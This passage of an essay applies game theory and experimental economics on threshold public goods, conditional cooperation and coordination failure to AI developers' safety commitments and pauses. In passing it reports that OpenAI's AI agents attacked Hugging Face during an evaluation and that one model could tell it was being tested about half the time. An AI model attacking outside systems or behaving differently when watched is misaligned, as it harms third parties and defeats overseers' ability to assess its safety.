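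Dawes and colleagues then changed the rules to remove one motive for not contributing at a time. Under a money-back guarantee, contributors got their $5 back if the group failed, so they didn't have to fear losing it. Under a fair-share rule, everyone had to pay if the group succeeded, so nobody could gain by holding back. In three replications, the guarantee worked no better than the basic game, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly.

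The six-developer example helps explain the difference. A money-back guarantee in version (b) would remove the lower limit on p, making it worthwhile to contribute at any p up to about 0.78, because a failed attempt would cost nothing. The fair-share rule would remove the upper limit, making it worthwhile to contribute at any p above about 0.40, because nobody would save anything by staying out. A person who expects the guarantee to persuade everybody else therefore has a reason to keep the money, whereas the same expectation under the fair-share rule is one more reason to contribute. Dawes and colleagues had predicted this difference, arguing that success under a guarantee undermines itself, and their subjects' expectations of one another gave that explanation some support.

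They also concluded that expectations were only part of the explanation, and the payoffs support this. A contribution cost $5 and brought the contributor an extra $10 only if it was pivotal, so a selfish person would contribute only if they thought the chance of being pivotal was at least 50%. If the other six people choose independently with the same probability, that chance can't exceed 33% with either threshold. Yet more than half of the people contributed, so some must have cared about the group or overestimated their chance of being pivotal.

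Fear also seems to discourage contributions in these games, though less than greed does. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, note that contributions in the 1986 experiment were somewhat, but not significantly, higher with the guarantee. They add that Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), who put 12 groups of five through repeated games in *Provision of step-level public goods*, found that refunds did increase contributions.

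The fair-share rule is hard to apply to AI developers because it requires someone who can make unwilling developers contribute. A contract between companies or a government could enforce the rule, but a voluntary statement of principles can't. Mengesha makes the related point that safety policies with real costs meet resistance unless the rules apply consistently to all competitors.

### How often groups reach the threshold

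Other experiments show more directly whether contributions keep up with thresholds. Ledyard reports two by Ramzi Suleiman and Amnon Rapoport in which five people held a total of 25 units and each received 10 more if the group contributed enough. Everyone started with five units in the first experiment, while starting amounts ranged from three to seven in the second.

| Units the group needed, out of 25 | Share contributed, equal starting amounts | Groups' success rate | Share contributed, unequal starting amounts | Groups' success rate |
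|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 53% | 85% | 54% | 80% |
| **15** | 66% | 80% | 63% | 65% |
| **20** | 73% | 39% | 60% | 12% |

When the groups with equal amounts needed 20 units, they contributed about 18 on average, but a threshold game gives no benefit for falling just short. Groups with unequal amounts contributed only about 15 and nearly always failed. The last column is more relevant to AI developers, because they differ in size far more than these students' allowances did.

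A higher threshold doesn't always increase contributions, either. In a later experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal with groups of three, contributions rose when the threshold went from one to two and fell when it went from two to three. Ledyard points out that the theory is also ambiguous until the payoffs are specified.

*The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market* (1989), by Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker, compared three thresholds over repeated rounds, keeping everything else the same. Contributions above the threshold still added to everyone's benefit, whereas in version (b) they are wasted. According to Ledyard, a higher threshold at first brought larger contributions and more failures to reach the threshold. Over later rounds, the increase in contributions disappeared but the failures remained.

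*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) reports a larger set of experiments. In each of 45 sessions, ten students with ten tokens apiece played the same game for 14 or 25 rounds. Groups contributed much more when the reward was larger. When the group needed 50 tokens and success paid each person 7.5, neither of two groups succeeded in any of 25 rounds, and both were contributing almost nothing by the end. When success paid 40, two groups contributed about 50 tokens a round and succeeded in 9 and 15 of the 25 rounds.

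Their results also show that a group's average contribution can be a misleading measure of its success. When groups needed 75 tokens and success paid each person 10, one group without a refund averaged 15 tokens a round and succeeded twice. Two groups with a refund averaged 72 and 67 tokens a round, more than four times as much, but succeeded only two and three times. Someone who saw only these averages would have thought the refund had nearly solved the problem.

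Groups did better when people could contribute part of their tokens instead of all or nothing. Ten people who need 50 tokens can each give five, which treats everyone alike and is an equilibrium. If each must give ten or none, five people have to contribute for everybody, and the group again has to settle which five. Developers could therefore make some measures easier to agree on by dividing them up. A joint fund for outside evaluators is easy to divide, but a delay may not be, because six short delays might protect nobody if the measure needs four long ones.

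Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, use a meta-analysis by Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks (2000) to put the typical success rate in threshold public goods games at 40 to 60%. The best-supported predictor of success is the step return, each person's benefit divided by an equal share of the total cost. In Suleiman and Rapoport's games, the step return fell from 5 to 3.3 to 2.5 as the threshold rose, so groups with higher thresholds had less to gain relative to the cost as well as a harder target. Croson and Marks also found that groups did better when their members had more to give relative to the threshold, but the effect was not statistically significant.

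The six-developer example has a high step return of 6. Its four contributions cost 4 in total, or two thirds per developer if split equally. If the benefit were 2 instead of 4, the step return would be 3, and a developer in version (b) would never have a selfish reason to contribute, since it would need a 50% chance of being pivotal. The experiments are only loosely comparable to decisions by real companies, because the participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and they knew exactly where the threshold was.

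Alberti and Cartwright tested whether richer groups do better by having 24 groups of five play 25 rounds with refunds, varying how much each person had available to give. Groups succeeded relatively often when members had plenty, and also when they had so little that nearly everyone had to give nearly everything. They did worst in between, when contributing was a real sacrifice but no single person was critical. A safety measure that needs most but not all of the leading developers faces the same problem. Requiring every developer to contribute would stop the free riding, but Alberti and Cartwright warn that without refunds this produces a weakest-link game, in which groups usually fail to coordinate.

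## Parties that contribute only if others do

The six developers in the earlier examples all faced the same payoffs, so each needed the same confidence before contributing. Among real companies, one might hold back a model on its own, another only if two rivals did too, and a third only if everybody did. A conditional contributor is a party that contributes only if it expects enough others to contribute, and its requirement is the number of others it must expect.

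Self-interest is one reason to contribute only if others do. In version (a), where a measure needs four developers and only contributors benefit, a selfish developer that could see everyone else's choice would contribute if at least three others did. The payoffs alone determine that threshold. The other reason is reciprocity, a willingness to make sacrifices for people who are making them too, which can lead someone to contribute even in a prisoner's dilemma.

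Selfish developers and reciprocators behave alike until a group has more contributors than it needs. In version (b), where everyone benefits, a selfish developer stops contributing once four others are contributing, but a reciprocator continues because the others are still doing their share. Reciprocators can therefore maintain a safety measure with one or two more contributors than it needs.

### Separating selfishness from pessimism

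Someone who contributes nothing in an ordinary experiment may be selfish, or may be willing to contribute if others do but expect that they won't. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, distinguished these two types with a version of the strategy method, which asks each person what they would do in every situation that could arise.

Their subjects played in groups of four, each with 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to a person who kept it, while a token in the common project paid 0.4 to each of the four members. Contributing a token therefore cost the contributor 0.6 and gave the other three a total of 1.2. If everyone contributed everything, each person ended with 32 instead of 20. But a person who kept everything while the other three gave everything ended with 44, so matching their contributions meant giving up 12. The game was a prisoner's dilemma,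 in which a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

Each person first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with the amount they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. A random draw picked one member of each group, and that person gave whatever their table specified for the average ordinary contribution of the other three. Anyone's table might be used, so a careless answer could cost real money. The subjects played only once, so nobody could contribute in the hope of a favour later.

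Half of the 44 subjects gave more when the others gave more, and about a third gave nothing regardless of what the others did. Another 14% gave more as the others' average contribution rose to about half their tokens, and less as it rose further. A selfish developer would behave roughly this way in version (b), although this game's payoffs did not reward doing so.

A sample of 44 is small, but the pattern has held up well. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications covering more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was still the most common type and free riding still frequent, while very few people contributed regardless of what others did. The shares depend on how strictly researchers define the types. Fallucchi and colleagues (2019), who sorted people by the shape of their answers, put 38.8% in a group that closely matched the others'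 average contribution.

Most conditional contributors in the 2001 experiment gave somewhat less than the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why contributions usually shrink when people play repeatedly. Suppose each person expects the others to repeat their last contributions and gives 80% of that average. A group that starts at 10 tokens each falls to 8, then to 6.4, and is below 1 by the twelfth round, even though nobody in it is a free rider.

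Free riders make contributions fall faster. If three people exactly match the average of what the others gave and the fourth always gives nothing, one of the three contributions each matcher sees is zero, so the matchers' own contributions shrink by a third each round and drop below 1 token in the seventh. With a threshold, the benefit disappears much sooner. If the first group needed an average contribution of 7 tokens, it would fail in the third round, while its members were still giving nearly a third of what they had.

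The participants were students risking small sums. In a company, the chief executive may feel bound to return a rival's restraint, but the directors, the shareholders and the next chief executive may not. Reciprocity is probably a weaker basis for agreements between companies than between people, so for companies it matters more whether the payoffs make the situation an assurance game.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado tested OpenAI models in this kind of game. Each model could keep 100 points or put them in a pool that was doubled and shared among four players. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, but o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed only 20% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step also made it contribute less. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less.

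*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports more varied behaviour over repeated rounds. Some models kept contributions high, others let them decline, and some stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. The reasoning models in the o1 series again did badly. These experiments recorded what the models gave but did not ask for a full table of conditional answers, so a low contribution could reflect either selfishness or low expectations of the other players. The models are also old now, and their successors may behave differently.

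### Why the order of requirements matters

Knowing how many conditional contributors a group has isn't enough to predict what it will do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows why with an imagined crowd of 100 people, each with a requirement, which he calls a "threshold." One person will riot whatever happens, the next will riot if one other person does, the next if two others do, and so on up to 99. The first rioter sets off the second, the two of them set off the third, and eventually everybody riots. If the person with a requirement of one is replaced by someone with a requirement of two, only the first person riots. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as mostly peaceful, even though they differ by only one person's requirement.

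The same thing can happen with six AI developers deciding whether to adopt a safety measure. Suppose each can see how many others have adopted it and joins once that number meets its requirement.

| Requirements of the six developers | Number contributing after each step | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5** | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | all six |
| **0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5** | 1 | one |
| **1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5** | 0 | none |
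| **0, 1, 2, 3, 3, never** | 1, 2, 3, 5 | five |

In the first row, the developer with a requirement of zero starts alone. That satisfies the second developer, and the two of them satisfy the third. Three contributors are enough for both developers with a requirement of three, and these five satisfy the last. In the second row, the second developer requires two others instead of one, so no one joins the first developer, even though the average requirement has risen only from 2.3 to 2.5.

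A developer that never joins does less damage in the last row than a slightly more cautious developer does in the second. If the measure needs four contributors, the last group still succeeds, with one more than it needs. Efforts to persuade the most reluctant company can therefore be wasted when the obstacle is a gap among the lowest thresholds.

The second group could still reach full contribution. If all six were already contributing, each would see five others and none would want to leave. The two developers with requirements of two could get the group there by joining together. Each would then see two contributors, the other one and the developer that started alone, and the remaining three would follow. An agreement between two companies could therefore have the same result as an agreement among six. A single developer might even go first if it knew the others' requirements and trusted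 them to act accordingly.

Granovetter's model treats contributors as interchangeable, which is a poor assumption for AI. A company worried about losing its lead cares much more about whether its closest rival has joined than about how many smaller companies have. The participation a company requires from others also changes over time. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that pausing for a month now puts a company about a month behind, but could put it several months behind once AI systems do all of a rival's research. Companies that would contribute first today may later contribute only if more others do.

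### The conditions AI companies have set

In April 2025, OpenAI added a condition to the Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

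OpenAI's clause is the reverse of a promise to join. OpenAI contributes by default but reserves the right to contribute less if a single rival doesn't contribute, so in a group of six it effectively requires all five others to contribute. If all six developers had the same clause and used it fully, one careless release would allow the other five to contribute less. The limits on the clause make such a collapse less likely, provided OpenAI interprets them strictly. Mengesha credits companies for stating conditions openly, but points out that clauses like this one only relax commitments and add no safety when competitors behave well.

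OpenAI may change or drop the clause, because it is rewriting the framework after its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports the rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic made its safety commitments more conditional in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. That promise now depends on what other developers do. The change is smaller than it sounds because, as Mengesha notes, Anthropic had already said it could lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without them. Semafor reported that an executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

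The current policy, which took effect in July 2026, includes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic would do | How many competitors must act first |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can or until it loses its lead | none |
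| **Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards** | match or exceed them, and delay until it can | all of them |
| **One competitor has a much better protection that costs no more to adopt** | make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | one |

These commitments leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has several close competitors and only some of them are careful. If four out of five had excellent safeguards and the fifth had none, the second commitment wouldn't apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but that is much weaker than promising to pause. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since the second commitment takes effect only after competitors have acted, a group of companies that made only this commitment could wait for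 one another forever.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some protections for the industry as a whole, because they would benefit society much less if only some developers adopted them. It also warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

The clearest conditional statement by an executive is also the most demanding, because its condition covers every country as well as every company. In January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if all of them joined, and he said he thought he would, according to a transcript published by the podcaster Liron Shapira. He added that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination, which is hard.

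If every developer has a requirement like that, everyone pausing is an equilibrium, but no developer will pause first. Anthropic's conditions for a credible slowdown were a little less strict. In June 2026, Quartz reported that Anthropic wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic reasonably argued that verification was needed because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead.

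Some other measures require much less participation from others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right." An accord at the White House later encouraged similar steps across the industry.

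On this measure, at least, Anthropic went first and OpenAI followed. OpenAI might also have acted without Anthropic's example, since it had its own reasons to reassure people after the Hugging Face incident. The follow-through has also been incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property.

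Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers another explanation for why companies copy one another. He says he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those employers then become much more interested in the practice. If so, the first company to adopt a measure makes adopting it more profitable for its rivals, who can follow without reciprocity or a formal agreement. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy also requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, and that this encourages others to race.

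### Delays that didn't wait for anyone

Companies sometimes hold back without assurance from their rivals. Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI confirmed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said it had also paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and that a training pause in September hurt its competitive position.

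These decisions count against the view that AI companies will never slow down first, but they don't show that OpenAI is indifferent to what its rivals do. A model that deceives its users or ignores its instructions is also a worse product and a legal risk, so OpenAI itself benefited from holding the model back. If that benefit was large enough, the delay was worthwhile whatever rivals did. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

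OpenAI's willingness to wait had limits, too. Rodriguez describes an earlier Astra model for which OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. Safety testers then found that, about half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. They told OpenAI they couldn't establish whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic made a similar choice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Here too, the company itself received some of the benefit, because it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

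The same announcement shows unusually directly how much longer a company would wait with others than alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the one it thinks everyone should adopt, and the rest depends on rules or on other companies. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

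Most companies seem willing to do something alone and more if others contribute too. This suggests that asking how much more they would do, and on what terms, is more useful than asking whether they are conditional contributors.

### Sincere conditions and excuses

In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June statement about a slowdown "cost-free" rhetoric. He thought the company was unlikely ever to take that option and that the statement was conveniently timed for its stock market flotation.

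When a company says it would pause if everyone else did, the statement alone proves little about whether it is sincere. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Both types would make the statement, so hearing it shouldn't change the observer's mind. But if 80% of sincere companies and only 20% of insincere ones would let outsiders inspect their work, then a company that allows inspection is 80% likely to be sincere.

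Inspection is a good test of sincerity. A company that sincerely wants its condition met has a reason to spend money on verification and to lobby for rules that bind everybody, while an insincere company would be embarrassed if the condition were met and should prefer that verification stay difficult. Amodei calls evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and Anthropic accepted them before its rivals had agreed to anything. This early acceptance counts against Marcus's reading, although less than it would if the evaluators had the full access that Anthropic promised. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so a company can be sincere and still unable to arrange the agreement it wants.

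A sincere condition should also cover a company's actual reasons for not contributing. Amodei's November essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first would disappear if every country joined. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he wouldn't, he isn't a conditional contributor to a full pause, because promises from other companies and countries can't persuade him. He could still contribute conditionally to a slowdown, which he supports.

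Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation in its title. If the title is correct, even a sincere promise to slow down with the others would depend on reciprocity, a motive that tends to fade.

Another warning sign is that a party changes its condition when events come close to meeting it. Anthropic's first two competitor commitments depend on its definition of a highly capable model, which the company revised in April and again in July 2026. Under the July revision, Anthropic doesn't count its test of a doubled rate of progress as met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors keep the overall rate constant. In November, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times.

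Anthropic has a reasonable explanation. It wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. It made the July change four months before METR's finding and explained it in a public changelog, which a company trying to escape its obligations quietly would not do. But a company that can redefine the trigger can also postpone its own obligations, and competitors deciding whether to rely on those obligations have to allow for that.

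Mengesha proposes removing some of this discretion. Companies would file plans with a public authority in advance, setting out what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. Such a promise would cost an insincere company much more than an interview would. Mengesha still expects resistance, because vague conditions leave companies more room to bargain with regulators and competitors, and a sincere company may value that room too.

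## Why groups fail even when everyone prefers success

Two developers in an assurance game can sincerely state their conditions for contributing, believe each other and still do nothing, because neither knows what the other will do. Economists call this strategic uncertainty. Crawford (1991) points out in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that it can persist even when every player has complete information about the game.

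The doubt matters more when contributing is expensive. In the original two-developer game, adopting the safety measure cost 1 and joint adoption was worth 4 to each developer. If the cost rises to 3, one developer's results become:

| | The other contributes | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1 | −3 |
| **Do not contribute** | 0 | 0 |

Joint adoption is still the best outcome for both developers, but the critical belief has risen from 25% to 75%. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will contribute, it now loses 1 on average by contributing, whereas before it gained 1. The safe choice is therefore to abstain.

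Two terms from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten describe this conflict. The payoff-dominant equilibrium pays every player the most. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. When the cost is 1, joint contribution is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. When the cost is 3, it is still payoff dominant, but joint abstention is risk dominant. Risk dominance switches at a cost of 2, where the critical belief passes 50%.

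*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, and that cooperating is therefore sound strategy as well as desirable. But as the stag hunt showed, whether cooperating is sound strategy depends on both the order and the size of the payoffs.

The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how much uncertainty about the other developer can matter. Suppose each of two developers must either always develop safely or always develop unsafely, and one that develops unsafely has some probability of losing everything. Mutual safety is an equilibrium once that probability reaches 51.5%, but safety is risk dominant only from about 66%. Between those figures, both developers prefer mutual safety, yet each should choose unsafe development if it has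 no idea what the other will do.

Faster safety research doesn't necessarily remove the bad equilibrium either. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

### What people do in pairs

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled eight experiments in which 970 people played two-player stag hunts. The players couldn't talk beforehand and didn't keep the same partner throughout. In some of the games, as in the developers' game, a player who chose the safe option got the same amount whatever the other did. Those games are useful to compare because, apart from scale, they differ only in their critical beliefs.

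| Critical belief | Players | Contributed in round 1 | Contributed in round 8 | Lowest and highest session in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **33%** | 10 | 90% | 100% | one session only |
| **50%** | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70% and 100% |
| **69%** | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36% and 69% |
| **75%** | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0% and 100% |
| **80%** | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0% and 50% |

The 75% row has the same proportions as the developers' game at a cost of 3. By the eighth round, everyone was contributing in at least one session and nobody was contributing in at least one other, although the payoffs were the same. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts this difference between sessions. The critical belief is a better guide, since contributions fall as it rises, and they fall more steeply once people have some experience.

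The players' attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the failures. Some experiments used a payment method designed to make people indifferent to risk, and it had no consistent effect. Familiarity may have helped. Among the games with a critical belief of 80%, contributions were higher in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often. This is mildly encouraging for a handful of AI companies that deal with one another regularly.

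### When one person can spoil the result

Larger groups do much worse if they depend on their least willing member. In the classic demonstration, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil put students in groups of 14 to 16 and had each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. In each round, a player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

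Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and everyone does best when all choose 7. Players have no incentive to free-ride, because a player who chooses less than the others lowers their own earnings too.

Even so, the groups never got close to the best outcome. Players' first choices varied widely, and no group's lowest effort was ever above 4. After each round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort, and players who had chosen more could see they had wasted money. According to Crawford, 72% of players were choosing the lowest possible effort by the tenth round. Telling players everyone's effort instead of just the lowest seems to have made little difference.

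Group size matters to a player deciding between 7 and 1. Choosing 1 guarantees 70 cents, so choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose 7. A single partner would need to be at least 50% likely to choose 7, but if there are 14 others who decide independently, each would need to be about 95% likely to.

The experimenters also had some of the same students play in pairs. When partners stayed together, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend. A small group was therefore not enough by itself to produce high effort. A player with a fixed partner could choose a high effort and accept a lower payoff now, hoping the partner would respond in the next round.

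The large groups also played a version in which effort was free, so nobody could lose by choosing 7. By the fifth round, 96% were choosing it. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84% of players were at the lowest effort, a faster collapse than the first. The players had just watched one another choose 7 repeatedly, but they could infer little from this about what the others would do once 7 was risky again. If a government temporarily covered the cost of a safety measure, developers might similarly lose confidence in one another when the subsidy ended.

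Van Huyck and his colleagues later paid players according to the group's median effort instead of its minimum, with a penalty for being far from the median. One cautious player could no longer lower everyone's pay. But groups of nine nearly always settled on their first-round median, so those that started in the middle usually stayed there. Early expectations may therefore have lasting effects on a safety measure that needs most developers rather than all of them.

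Group size also matters when free-riding is possible. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated less in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, even when the main payoffs were held constant. They attribute the decline to greater strategic uncertainty.

### How small doubts can settle the outcome

An assurance game has two equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that theory can predict which one players will reach if they are slightly unsure about the payoffs, though it seems unable to do so otherwise. In their method, called a global game, each player gets a private estimate of the payoffs with a small error. In games with two players and two choices, only the risk-dominant choice survives as the errors become very small.

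In the two-developer example, joint adoption is still worth 4 to each, but now neither knows the exact cost, which is the same for both. Each has its own estimate of the cost and can't see the other's. The cost could be above 4, in which case the measure is never worthwhile, or below zero, in which case it pays for itself.

A developer that estimates the cost of contributing at more than 4 won't contribute. If a developer's estimate is just below 4, the other developer's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is nearly a 50% chance that the other's estimate is above 4 and it will refuse. Contributing then brings little more than 2 on average, which is less than the cost of almost 4, so this developer refuses too. Both developers can work this out, so the point of refusal moves slightly below 4, and the same argument applies to a developer just under the new point. This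 continues until the point reaches 2, where a 50% chance of getting 4 exactly covers the cost.

The same reasoning works starting from low cost estimates. A developer whose estimate is below zero contributes regardless of what the other does. One whose estimate is just above zero has roughly a 50% chance of being joined, so it contributes too. Repeating this step raises the estimate below which a developer contributes until it also reaches 2. The only strategy left is to contribute when the estimated cost is below 2. The developers therefore contribute when the cost is 1 and abstain when it is 3, even if both are almost certain of the cost.

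Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extend this to larger groups and show that players can reach the same answer by a simple rule. Each player estimates the payoffs, treats every possible share of the other players contributing as equally likely, and makes the best choice on that assumption. The assumption is correct for a player who is indifferent between contributing and not contributing. Such a player cannot tell where its estimate ranks in the group, so every possible number of other contributors is equally likely.

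In the version of the six-developer example where only contributors benefit, the rule assigns a probability of one sixth to each possible number of other contributors, from zero to five. Contributing costs 1 and success is worth 4.

| Contributors needed | Chance that enough others contribute | Expected gain from contributing | Highest cost at which contributing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four** | 3/6 | 1 | 2 |
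| **Five** | 2/6 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| **All six** | 1/6 | −1/3 | 0.67 |

The rule predicts success when the measure needs four or five developers and failure when it needs all six, even though each would gain 3 from success. Requiring the last developer to take part can therefore be enough to stop the others from contributing. If a safety certificate would work with five companies, withholding it from everyone until the sixth joins is a poor way to pressure the sixth.

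The chance that all five others contribute is much higher than the 1 in 32 it would be if each tossed a coin, because the developers have similar estimates and so tend to make the same choice. Morris and Shin also note that repeated dealings and institutions often let players do better than the theory predicts.

The method doesn't carry over directly to the version in which the measure needs four developers and all six benefit. Each step in the argument assumed that a developer never becomes less willing to contribute as it expects more others to, which isn't true of a threshold public good. Applying the rule anyway gives an average loss of 1/3, because a contributor is pivotal in only one of the six equally likely cases, but this figure isn't a reliable prediction.

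Morris and Shin show that if this assumption fails at the point of indifference, then for some patterns of error there is no equilibrium in which players contribute on one side of a cutoff and not on the other. The more general proof by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, also requires that each player's incentive to contribute rise as others contribute. They warn that even then, the selected equilibrium may depend on details of the errors.

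### Testing the theory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, tested whether people behave this way. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions of 15 people each. In every situation, each person chose between a safe payment and a risky one. The risky option paid Y, an amount between 10 and 90, if enough people chose it, and nothing otherwise. The larger Y was, the fewer people it needed. In 13 sessions everyone knew Y exactly, and in the other 12 each person saw a private estimate that could be off by up to 10.

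In most sessions, the risky option succeeded only if at least 15 × (80 − Y)/60 people chose it. When the safe option paid 20, the group did best by taking the risk whenever Y was above 20. A player who thought every number of other risk-takers was equally likely would take the risk only when Y was above 44, where success needed nine people. A player who wanted to be certain of success would take it only when Y was above 76, where one person was enough.

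When everyone knew Y, players settled on cutoffs between the global game's prediction and the one that would have been best for the group. They took more risks than the theory predicts, but fewer than would have been best for them. The cutoffs also moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. With private estimates, the cutoffs were slightly closer to the theory's prediction, and outcomes were about equally predictable in both kinds of session. This goes against the idea that shared information makes behaviour erratic by allowing more than one equilibrium.

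For the six developers, the experiment suggests that the global-game figures are somewhat too pessimistic but a fair guide to how changes in costs and thresholds affect contributions. However, the players all faced the same payoffs, which AI companies don't. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied players with different payoffs and found that the equal-likelihood rule predicted their choices better than the full theory did.

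### A few committed racers

In a global game, players have small doubts about facts that affect them all. Developers may have much larger doubts about one another's motives, and *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how such doubts can destroy restraint. In its model, two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither build, but there is a small chance that it would build regardless of what the other did. Each country knows its own preferences but not the other's.

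The same model can describe two AI developers. Suppose a developer loses 10 if it holds back while its rival races, and gains 0.4 if it is the only one to race. Racing also has a cost, in money and danger, which differs between developers, and each developer knows only its own. If every cost between 0 and 8 is equally likely, there is a 5% chance that a developer's cost is below 0.4, and it then races whatever its rival does. With any higher cost, it would prefer that neither raced.

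A developer should race if its cost is less than 0.4 times the chance that its rival holds back plus 10 times the chance that its rival races. If it expects only committed racers to race, that sum is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88. Any developer with a cost below 0.88 therefore races too, which raises the chance of racing to 11%. At 11%, a developer should race if its cost is below about 1.46, which raises the chance to 18%. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. In the only equilibrium, both developers are certain to race, even though there is a 90% chance that neither is a committed racer.

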